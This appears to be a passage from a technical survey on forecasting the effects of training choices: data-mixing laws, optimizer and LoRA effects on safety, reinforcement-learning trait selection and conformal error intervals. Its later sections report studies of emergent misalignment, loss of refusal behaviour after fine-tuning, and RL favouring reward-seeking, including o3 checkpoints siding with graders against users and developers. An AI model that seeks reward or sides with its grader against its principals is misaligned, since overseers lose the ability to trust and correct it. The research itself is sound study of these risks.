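Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from domain i, and r₁ to rₘ are the m domains' shares of the mixture. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no mixture can remove, and kᵢ sets the scale of the rest. A negative tᵢⱼ means data from domain j helps the model predict domain i.

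Suppose the loss on code is 1 + 2 × exp(−2r), where r is the share of code. The loss is 3.00 without code, 1.74 at a half share and 1.27 with code alone. Averaging the two extremes would give 2.14 for the half share, so the losses themselves are not additive. Subtracting the constant and taking logarithms makes them additive again:

log(Lᵢ − cᵢ) = log kᵢ + tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ

The formula therefore still assumes additivity, but on a different scale.

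To fit the mixing law, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained small models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text, using 24 mixtures for fitting and 8 for testing. The average error on the test mixtures was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text. For comparison, the losses on books and web text are around 3. They compared four candidate formulas on the same mixtures before choosing this one, so these error figures may be slightly optimistic. For larger models, they first extrapolated the loss on each mixture they had tried to more training steps and more weights, then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. With a mixture chosen this way, a model with 1 billion weights performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

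*Aioli* (2024) found that the same kind of formula fits well across six data settings, with an average R² of 0.991. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) compared several laws, including the additive law from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), on 64 models with 1 billion weights, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains.

| Law | Loss on domain i at a fixed model and dataset size | Fitted numbers for 17 domains | Average relative error on held-out mixtures |
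|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ) | 323 | 7.0% |
| Additive | Eᵢ + 1/(Σⱼ Cᵢⱼrⱼ^γᵢⱼ) | 595 | 2.2% |
| Dai and Zheng | cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Drᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ | 85 | 1.5% |

In the last formula, D is the amount of training data and xᵢ is the part of the model's limited capacity that goes to domain i. A larger share for one domain takes capacity from the others, so the formula accounts for interactions between domains without a separate coefficient for every pair. The additive law also had a lower average error than the exponential law in absolute terms, but by a much smaller margin (0.052 compared with 0.059).

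All these laws predict loss in pre-training. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and Xing, 2025) extends the approach to fine-tuning, but it also chooses the mixture that minimises validation loss.

### The best mixture changes with scale

Small runs are useful for choosing a mixture only if the best proportions stay roughly the same in larger runs. *RegMix* relies on this, using 512 models with 1 million weights each to choose a mixture for a model a thousand times larger. Under the additive law, the best mixture is exactly the same at every scale.

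Dai and Zheng found that the best mixture changes with model size. They fitted their law to models with 200 million weights and used it to choose a mixture for 700 million. At the larger size, this mixture gave a lower loss than the one best for the small models.

A small change in the data mixture can abruptly change what a model learns. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but 80% of them at a 40% share. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters still memorized almost nothing at a 20% share after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models have lower thresholds, so a test on a small model can miss what a larger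 one would learn from the same dataset. They found that the threshold follows a power law in model size, which makes it predictable for this kind of data.

Repetition is another cause, and *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that it is why small mixture experiments fail to scale. Suppose a dataset of 1 billion tokens makes up 10% of the mixture. A trial on 1 billion tokens uses a tenth of the dataset and repeats none of it, while a full run on 100 billion tokens with the same proportions goes through the whole dataset ten times.

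Other results are more encouraging. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture chosen with a model of 8 billion weights also beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion, though that is only twice the size and does not show that the mixture was the best possible. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that the exact best split of a budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning transferred inconsistently between model sizes, but the range of nearly optimal splits transferred much more reliably. Developers can therefore use small models to rule out poor mixtures, but cannot rely on them for the exact proportions to use with a large model.

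### Loss and behaviour

An accurate forecast of a model's loss may not accurately predict its behaviour. Even for ordinary ability, *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds a separate law to convert predicted loss into benchmark accuracy.

A rough calculation shows why side effects are harder to predict. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model begin a harmful answer 5% of the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The probability of each good response falls to 95% of its former value, which raises the loss by −log(0.95) = 0.051 per response. Over a response of 100 tokens, this is about 0.0005 per token, which is about one fourteenth of the average error of Ye, Liu and colleagues' formula on the test mixtures for books. Even a 30% rate of harmful answers would raise the loss by only 0.0036 per token.

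Loss is somewhat informative when the dataset stays the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful datasets and compared their loss on that data with their answers to unrelated questions. Lower loss usually went with more misalignment. They also tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. In some runs, however, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

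Zhang and colleagues did not test mixtures, but their result suggests that if one ingredient is harmful, the mixture with the lowest loss on that ingredient may also cause the most misalignment, which would be a problem for a mixing law. A more basic problem appears in the code mixtures, where a model trained with 90% insecure code has two very different misalignment rates depending on the system prompt. The model has only one training loss, so the loss alone cannot predict both rates.

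A direct test would be to train models on the same ingredients in about ten different proportions, with several seeds per proportion. The researcher would fit one formula to the losses and another to the misalignment rates with and without cues, then compare the two formulas' errors on held-out proportions.

### New proportions and new ingredients

Predicting the effect of an unseen mixture is interpolation only when the tested mixtures cover the region around it. Ye, Liu and colleagues argue that it is only interpolation because every share lies between 0 and 1. But in the biography experiment, the 410-million-weight model went from remembering almost nothing to remembering 80% between two neighbouring tested shares, and a smooth curve through those points would give little information about a 35% share.

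| Planned change | What past runs can show |
|---|---|
| A share between two tested shares | The likely outcome, if it changes smoothly between them |
| A share below the lowest one tested | Little, even though the share lies between 0 and 1 |
| The same shares in a much larger dataset | The effect of the proportions, but not of more examples or repeats |
| Two known datasets that no past run combined | Their separate effects, but not their interaction |
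| A dataset that no past run used | Nothing specific to that dataset |

A mixing law has no coefficient for a new dataset, because that dataset's share was zero in every past run. Adding an eighteenth domain to the exponential law in the comparison above would require 37 new numbers: 17 for its effects on the existing domains and 20 to predict the loss on the new one. Dai and Zheng leave predictions for unseen domains to future work.

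*Domain2Vec* (2025) suggests a way around this. It describes each dataset as a combination of known "meta-domains", so adding a new dataset only changes their proportions. Its formula, fitted to 10,500 small models, ranked unseen proportions with a correlation above 90%. That test covered new proportions of the meta-domains themselves. The method is safe to use on a new dataset only if the description captures whatever causes the side effect. Secure and insecure answers to the same programming requests might both be described as ordinary code, and the formula would then give the same forecast for both.

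## Predicting across optimizers and training methods

Changing the training procedure can change the side effects of fine-tuning, even with the same model and data mixture. A standard formula for predicting the effect of a single small training step includes the optimizer explicitly. It needs two gradients, both of which a developer can compute on the base model.

### What one training step does to a behaviour

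Let L be the loss on the fine-tuning data, and let f be a measure of the behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the average log-probability of a set of harmful answers. Their gradients are ∇L and ∇f. One training step changes the weights by

Δw = −ηP∇L

where η is the learning rate and P stands for the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient. If the step is small, the behaviour changes by about ∇fᵀΔw, which gives

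change in f ≈ −η ∇fᵀP∇L

For SGD, P is the identity matrix. For Adam, it is a diagonal matrix with entries of about 1/√v, where v is a running average of each weight's squared gradient. On Adam's first step, v is the square of the current gradient, so every weight moves by about η and its gradient determines only the direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of the loss L and of a measure f of the behaviour are ∇L = (10, 1) and ∇f = (1, −5). SGD changes f by −η(10 × 1 − 1 × 5) = −5η. Adam's first step changes it by −η(1 × 1 − 1 × 5) = +4η. Both steps lower the loss, but SGD makes the behaviour rarer and Adam makes it more common.

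Muon replaces a weight matrix's gradient G with (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G, which has the same singular vectors but equal singular values. If G is a 2 × 2 matrix with 3s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, the result is the identity matrix. Muon therefore does not change the two off-diagonal weights, although their gradients are not zero, while Adam's first step changes all four weights by the same amount. For a behaviour whose gradient is 1 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, the predicted change at learning rate η is −2η with SGD and Muon and +2η with Adam.

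LoRA restricts how the weights can change. It represents a weight matrix as W₀ + BA, where B starts at zero and A at random values. On the first SGD step, only B changes, so the full matrix changes by −ηGAᵀA. For a matrix with 4,096 columns and a rank-32 LoRA, this step can change the matrix along only 32 of the 4,096 input directions, and the random seed determines which ones. The table applies this to the two-weight model with a rank-1 LoRA.

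| Training method | Change in the weights | Change in f |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | −η(10, 1) | −5η |
| Adam, first step | −η(1, 1) | +4η |
| LoRA with SGD, A = (0.6, 0.8) | −η(4.08, 5.44) | +23.1η |
| LoRA with SGD, A = (0.8, −0.6) | −η(5.92, −4.44) | −28.1η |

The two LoRA rows differ only in their random starting values. A model this small exaggerates the effect, because a LoRA of higher rank averages over many directions.

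P is a fixed matrix only for SGD. For Adam and Muon, it depends on the current gradient, and both optimizers also carry over momentum from earlier steps. For LoRA, P depends on A and B, which change during training. AdamW also shrinks every weight a little at each step, which adds a term that doesn't depend on the data.

### Scoring individual examples

The loss is an average over training examples, so the formula splits into one score per example, −η∇fᵀP∇Lᵢ. Gradient-based data selection uses these scores to keep examples predicted to improve a skill, or to remove examples predicted to increase an unwanted behaviour.

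Influence functions have a similar form. They estimate how f would change if the developer gave example i slightly more weight and trained to the minimum of the loss again:

influence of example i = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ

H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its inverse accounts for how the other examples limit the change in the weights. The optimizer does not appear in the formula because the formula assumes that training ends at the same minimum whichever optimizer is used. Fine-tuning often stops after a few passes over the data, well before any minimum, in which case the final weights depend on the optimizer. H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so researchers have to approximate it for a language model.

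Assuming the wrong optimizer can reverse a score's sign. A filter built for SGD would score the example with ∇L = (10, 1) at −5η and keep it as protective, but training on it with Adam would make the behaviour more common. With Adam, an example's score also depends on the rest of its batch. If a second example has the gradient (−8, 1), the batch average is (1, 1) and Adam's P on the first step is the identity. The first example then contributes −2.5η instead of +4η, and the second contributes +6.5η. To account for the optimizer, LESS, a 2024 selection method, applies Adam's rescaling to the training gradients, but it still has to take P from a particular moment in training.

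### From one step to a whole run

The formula can fail even with the right optimizer. If the base model already refuses harmful requests as well as it can, no small change to the weights improves f, so ∇f is zero. The first-order forecast is then zero for every dataset, and any damage comes from the higher-order terms the formula leaves out.

The gradient also turns as the weights move. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, g the initial gradient and H again the matrix of second derivatives. For plain gradient descent with small steps,

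w(t) − w(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + …

The second term can point in directions that the first does not. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this to build a theory of how models lose their safety training. They start from evidence that safety depends on a small part of the model. In one earlier experiment, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had little effect. If fine-tuning on mathematics problems acted like a random update, it should almost completely miss the directions that safety depends on. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, a random update puts on average less than a ten-millionth of its squared length into any given 100 directions.

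Springer and colleagues argue that it misses them only at first. If curvature pushes the weights along a sensitive direction with acceleration a, they have moved at²/2 along it by time t. If λ measures how sharply safety falls off in that direction, the damage is

½λ(at²/2)² = λa²t⁴/8

Doubling the training then multiplies the damage by 16. If the law held for a whole run, the damage after the first tenth would be one ten-thousandth of the final damage, too small for any probe run to detect.

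They prove that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient nearly avoids them, and curvature pushes the weights into them. They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that is true only when all three conditions hold. They checked the first condition on real models but did not measure the third, because calculating the curvature takes too much compute. They also did not test the predicted growth rate.

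Springer and colleagues also tested an overlap score, which measures how far a run moved the weights along the sensitive directions. The score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones under full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA. They present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but it uses the weight changes from a finished run. Nobody has shown that the weight changes from a probe run would work as well.

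One defence based on first-order reasoning removes training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that such conflicts are enough to damage safety but are not required, so a dataset that passes this filter can still do harm. According to the paper, after fine-tuning on harmless data, the model still recognises harmful requests internally, but the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal are disrupted.

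### Why small weight changes are no guarantee

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves a limit on how far a developer can prevent side effects by keeping the weights close to their starting values. It defines spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on inputs the developer did not mean to affect.

Two optimizers can fit the same training example equally well and still change a model's other outputs by different amounts. Suppose a model's output is w · x, and the developer trains it on one input, x = (3, 4), whose output should rise by 5. Gradient descent can move the weights only along x, so it ends at Δw = (0.6, 0.8) for any sufficiently small learning rate. This raises the output for the input (10, 0) by 6 and leaves the output for (4, −3) unchanged. A sign-based optimizer moves both weights equally and ends at about Δw = (0.71,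 0.71). It also raises the training output by 5, but it raises the other two outputs by about 7.1 and 0.71.

For models in general, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

spillover ≥ c(γr/σ)²

Here r is the size of the error that fine-tuning has to correct, σ is the largest effect that a weight change of length 1 can have on the training outputs, and c is a constant that includes the scale of the outputs. The overlap γ is the smallest effect that a weight change of length 1 made only by combining gradients from the training examples can have on the other inputs. In experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, spillover followed this overlap, not the distance between inputs.

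The proof covers gradient descent with a squared loss and few training examples. Because γ is a minimum, the bound gets weaker with every example added, and it may be almost uninformative for a run on 6,000 examples. The bound also applies to the size of the change, not its direction, so it cannot distinguish a change that gives the model a new tone of voice from one that makes it malicious.

### Learning rate and training length

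In language models, a lower learning rate can change the result even once the model has fitted the data, contrary to what the linear example suggests. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein's low-rate run prevented most of the misalignment that GPT-4o otherwise develops when fine-tuned on insecure code.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how learning rate and training length trade off. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol has several equivalent forms. In one case there were six forms, and they fine-tuned the models on text that used only three. Before fine-tuning, the models produced the other three forms about half the time. They soon almost never produced them, but their hidden states still represented all six forms as equivalent for orders of magnitude more steps.

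With Adam at learning rate η, the deleted forms disappeared from the output after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while the hidden states changed after a number proportional to 1/η². Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the slower change to accumulated noise. A random walk of N steps of size η ends about η√N from its starting point, so reaching a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

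Training for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and for 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁵ gives the same product of rate and steps, so both runs should suppress the behaviour equally, but the second would have gone only a tenth of the way towards losing the representation. A predictor that uses only the product would treat the two runs as identical, and one that uses only hidden states might detect almost no change in a model whose answers have already changed.

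These experiments also support the first-order formula within its limits. The size of the first gradient step explained how quickly each kind of rule disappeared from the output, but not the later loss of representations. A transformer trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one of them went through the same two stages. Nobody has tested whether emergent misalignment follows the same scaling.

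Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tracked side effects during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and mathematical data, each in clean, mildly bad and strongly bad versions, and tested the model every two steps. A judge model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

In the runs on bad medical data, hallucination began rising at the second step and malice between steps 14 and 16. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 with mildly bad data and 47 with strongly bad data. In the mathematics runs, the hallucination score rose above 60, but malice stayed below 1. Rising hallucination therefore did not reliably predict malice across these runs.

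Park, Chauhan and Liu suggest using hallucination as an early warning of malice and say it appears 18 to 22 checkpoints earlier. That doesn't fit their other figures, because with a checkpoint every two steps, 18 checkpoints is 36 steps, but malice began by step 16. The order of the two traits seems more reliable than the length of the gap, though even the order is based on one model and six runs.

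### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained two models on seven datasets with each method. A judge then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
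| Mathematics, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Openly harmful data | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

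For Qwen, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by an average of 0.02 points, and never by more than 0.6. For Llama, full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA with five of the seven datasets and less with the other two. A developer therefore can't convert a LoRA result into a full fine-tuning result by adding a constant.

The examples chosen by gradient show the largest difference. A gradient-matching method picked them from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, as likely to damage safety. Full fine-tuning on them did damage safety in both models. With LoRA, they left Llama almost as safe as before, and slightly safer than the random examples did. A developer who tested these examples on Llama with LoRA and then switched to full fine-tuning would have expected a score near 1.2 and got 3.7.

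The table doesn't report variation between seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise. LoRA also usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so switching between them tends to change two settings at once. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning from number lists disappeared under full fine-tuning, which is the opposite pattern from most of the Llama results. TuneAhead's past runs all used LoRA, so they contain no information about either pattern.

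### Adam against other optimizers

None of the fine-tuning studies described so far changes only the optimizer and measures a side effect. The algebra shows that the optimizer can reverse a forecast for one step, but not how often this happens in real models or whether the reversal lasts through a whole run.

A direct test would fine-tune one model on the same datasets with SGD, AdamW and Muon, using several seeds for each. Comparing the models at the same training loss would be fairer than giving all three optimizers the same learning rate, because a rate of 10⁻⁴ produces a different step size with each. The datasets should include insecure code and the gradient-chosen Alpaca examples, whose effects already seem to depend on the training settings.

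Before such a test, a developer who plans to switch optimizers can at least compute the first-order forecast with each version of P. If the two forecasts have different signs, past runs with the old optimizer are weak evidence about the new one. Even if the signs match, the whole run may still turn out differently.

### Reinforcement learning

Switching to reinforcement learning is a larger change than switching optimizers, because the model generates much of its own training data. A grader scores the model's responses, training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and the updated model generates the next batch.

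Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe what happens to a trait that the reward does not mention. Give each response a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 otherwise. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. The average of ω is 1, so the average trait level T changes by

ΔT = average(ωs) − average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

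This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average trait in a population. A second term appears if the score of a given response changes during training, which can happen when researchers measure the trait in the model's hidden states.

In a hypothetical example, the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and one update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 and the probability of wrong answers by 0.9.

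| Response | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 33% |
| Correct, not flattering | 20% | 22% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong, not flattering | 40% | 36% |

Flattery rises from 40% to 42% because correct answers are flattering more often than wrong ones. If the update raises each response's probability in proportion to its reward, a developer can forecast this first change from the covariance of reward and flattery in the base model's own responses. This forecast is the counterpart of the first-order formula and fails in a similar way over a longer run. Flattery can never pass 60%, its share among correct answers, because once every answer is correct, they all earn the same reward. Extrapolating the initial rise of two points per update would instead predict 100% flattery after 30 updates.

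Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small models with GRPO, a method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and it earned a reward only for the correct answer. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. It did not learn this habit when the hints were right 10% of the time, or 25%, which is the accuracy of guessing among four options.

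The equation's estimate of the change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates, and the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. Close matches are expected because the equation is an identity, which must hold if ω is estimated accurately. The researchers can compute ω only after the update, so they call the equation an accounting mechanism and not a way to forecast training.

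In the second experiment, features that correlated positively with reward before training generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. But they levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The correlation in the base model therefore helped predict the direction of the change but not its size.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which reinforcement learning can amplify a model's existing tendencies even when the reward neither favors nor penalizes them. Two base models with slightly different tendencies could therefore behave very differently after the same training.

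Some forecasts over longer runs do work. Tests on eight models and seven algorithms found that the main part of the weight change in reinforcement learning grows almost linearly. Extrapolating it from an early part of the run retained more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This result is about ability, and the same method could fail to predict a side effect if that effect depends on the part of the weight change that the extrapolation leaves out.

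### Which traits training selects

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced trait selection decomposition. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Earlier arguments about these pressures were mostly qualitative. The researchers verified the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. To make predictions with it, a developer would have to estimate the pressures before the run.

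It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in any task.

A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose a trick specific to one environment starts out 10,000 times as probable as a general strategy, and that whenever a strategy succeeds, the update multiplies its weight by 1.01. The developer can run 1,000 updates.

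| Environments | Updates that favour each trick | Updates that favour the general strategy | Final ratio of general strategy to trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 to 1 |

Each trick gains only from updates in its own environment, while the general strategy gains from all of them. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more detailed toy model, reaches a similar result. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, however improbable it is at the start.

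Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of o3 from later in a reinforcement-learning run sided more with their grader against users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the first result, but developers cannot assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning will show the effect. Neither experiment tested the prediction about variety, which would require varying the number of environments while keeping compute fixed.

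## Error estimates, and when to withhold a prediction

A domain check shows only whether a run falls inside the tested range, but a developer usually also needs to know how large the error could be. Suppose a predictor forecasts that 2% of a model's answers will be misaligned, and the developer can tolerate 5%. The decision would change only if the forecast were more than 3 points too low. An error estimate for each forecast helps the developer judge whether an error that large is plausible, as long as the estimate holds for the planned run.

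### Agreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models fitted to slightly different versions of the same data. With TuneAhead, for example, a developer could draw ten random samples of the past runs, fit a set of trees to each, and treat the spread of the ten forecasts as a sign of the likely error. Khurshid and colleagues compared several domain measures and found that this kind of disagreement between models did best on average.

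However, models fitted to the same runs can agree and all be wrong. Leaving out each of the four unbranched alkanes in turn gives four slightly different boiling-point lines.

| Compound | Forecasts of the four lines, °C | True value, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | −87, −84, −82, −73 | −162 |
| Neopentane | 36, 37, 37, 41 | 10 |

The four models' forecasts for methane have a standard deviation of 6 degrees, but their average is off by 80. All four models assume a straight line and lack a descriptor for branching, so their disagreement can't reflect either mistake. Extrapolation may be even harder to detect with an ensemble of trees, because every tree's forecast stays flat beyond the range of past data and the forecasts don't spread out.

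Tests on molecules show the same weakness. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) fitted models to the older results in 15 sets of laboratory measurements from AstraZeneca and tested them on later ones. Pronounced shifts over time made ensembles and other common uncertainty estimates less reliable, even though an ensemble's disagreement should in theory grow when a compound lies outside the domain.

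Ensemble disagreement may reflect mixed outcomes among similar known cases, including known cliffs, more than it reflects novelty. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, predicted whether compounds cross the blood–brain barrier. Their uncertainty score, which was almost entirely ensemble disagreement, correlated at 0.53 with how much the measured outcomes varied among a compound's closest known relatives, but at only 0.16 with how unfamiliar the compound was. Their ensemble had only three members, so a larger one might do better.

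### An interval from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into an interval for its next forecast. For a 90% interval with 99 calibration runs, the steps are:

1. Fit the predictor to one set of past runs, then leave it unchanged.
2. Forecast 99 other past runs and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and call the 90th one q.
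4. For a new run with forecast ŷ, give the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

If q is 2.4 points and the forecast is 68%, the interval runs from 65.6% to 70.4%. For TuneAhead, q would probably lie between 2 and 3 points, since 82.5% of its test forecasts came within 2 points and 95.1% within 3.

The 90% comes from ranking the new run's unknown error among the 99 known ones. If the new run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than q. The errors needn't be normally distributed, and the predictor needn't be good, though a bad one gets a wide interval. For n calibration runs and an allowed error rate of α, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives q's place in the sorted list as (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 90% interval therefore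 needs at least nine calibration runs, and with exactly nine, q is the largest error.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs and new runs. With a particular set of 99 calibration runs, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 19 by about 6.5. The 90% is also an average over different kinds of run. For example, an interval of ±3 points covers 95.1% of TuneAhead's test runs overall, but only 82.8% of those with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 8, a small group of probably 29 runs.

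More elaborate versions let the width vary from run to run. Srivastava and Kassetty used one that starts from the model's own estimate of the range and widens it by the same amount for every compound. This conformal step corrected the coverage but couldn't change the order of the widths, so the same compounds still looked most uncertain.

### When the new run is not like the old ones

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. A new base model breaks this assumption, as does switching from AdamW to Muon. If 99 runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the hundredth uses Llama, the hundredth run's error may not be equally likely to take any place in the list. If errors are normally distributed and twice as large on the new model, a 90% interval covers the true outcome only 59% of the time.

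Luo and colleagues' results suggest that an error interval measured on one model can be too narrow for another. If a developer had reused the original model's ±3-point interval on Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2-0.5B, about a quarter of the outcomes would have fallen outside it instead of a twentieth, even with TuneAhead refitted to runs on the new model.

Conformal prediction has a longer record in drug discovery, though most of it comes from old data. Only one of the 28 studies listed in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery* (Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, 2019) checked its predictions with new experiments. *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* (Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the compounds change. Its models classified compounds as active or inactive, and the conformal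 step could also return both labels or neither. The target was to include the correct label 80% of the time.

| Test | Correct label included, % | Exactly one label given, % |
|---|---|---|
| 12 public datasets, cross-validation | 81 | 93 |
| Same datasets, newest compounds | 56 | 83 |
| Same, with newer calibration compounds | 76 | 74 |
| Liver toxicity, cross-validation on public data | 81 | 81 |
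| Liver toxicity, a company's own compounds | 47 | 89 |
| Same, with the company's compounds for calibration | 82 | 38 |

On the company's compounds, the liver model gave a single label more often than before but was wrong far more often. Replacing the calibration compounds restored the coverage without refitting the model. However, most answers became inconclusive, because the model still lacked information about compounds like the company's.

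Srivastava and Kassetty isolated the effect of the calibration data by keeping the model and the test compounds fixed. In one test, they predicted how readily compounds from new chemical families dissolve in fat. Their 90% intervals contained the true value for 84.1% of these compounds when calibrated on familiar families, and for 90.4% when calibrated on new ones. In their blood–brain barrier test, coverage stayed above the target with either calibration set, so a shift does not always cause a shortfall.

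Weighted conformal prediction can repair some shifts without new measurements. It gives each calibration run the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x among planned runs) / (frequency of x among calibration runs)

where x stands for the run's descriptors. Suppose 20% of the calibration runs used small batches but half of the planned runs will. Each small-batch run gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If small batches cause larger errors, q rises. In an illustration in *Conformal Drug Property Prediction with Density Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2023), such weights move the threshold from 0.64 to 0.71.

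*KMM-CP* (2026) gives two conditions that the method needs. The planned cases must overlap with the calibration cases, and the same descriptors must still lead to the same distribution of outcomes. An optimizer that no calibration run used fails the first condition, because the weight would divide by its frequency among calibration runs, which is zero. A new base model may also fail the second, since two models can respond differently to datasets with identical descriptors. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) used weights to correct for a different change, in which some outcomes become more common, and improved coverage for solubility without retraining. This could help if harmful datasets became more frequent but looked the same as before. For a new base model, the dependable fix is to collect calibration runs on that model.

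### What a longer probe run can reduce

Some errors shrink if the developer watches more of the training before making a forecast. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast after c probe steps into two parts:

error(c) = F + V(c), with V(c) ≈ Kc^(−α)

F is the floor, the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run. V(c) is the uncertainty that more probing can remove. K sets the size of V(c), and α sets how fast it shrinks (this α is unrelated to the error rate above). The table uses invented values, with a floor of 1 squared point in both columns.

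| Probe steps | Typical error if α = 1 and K = 100 | Typical error if α = 0.5 and K = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |

Luo, Wang and Tang sort tasks into three regimes according to F and α.

| Regime | Floor | Decay | Example | Value of a longer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Sufficient | Low | Fast | Judging whether a review is positive | Small, because facts about the data are nearly enough |
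| Dynamic-Critical | Low | Slow | Arithmetic word problems | Large |
| Noise-Dominant | High | Any | Data with many wrong labels | Small, because the floor remains |

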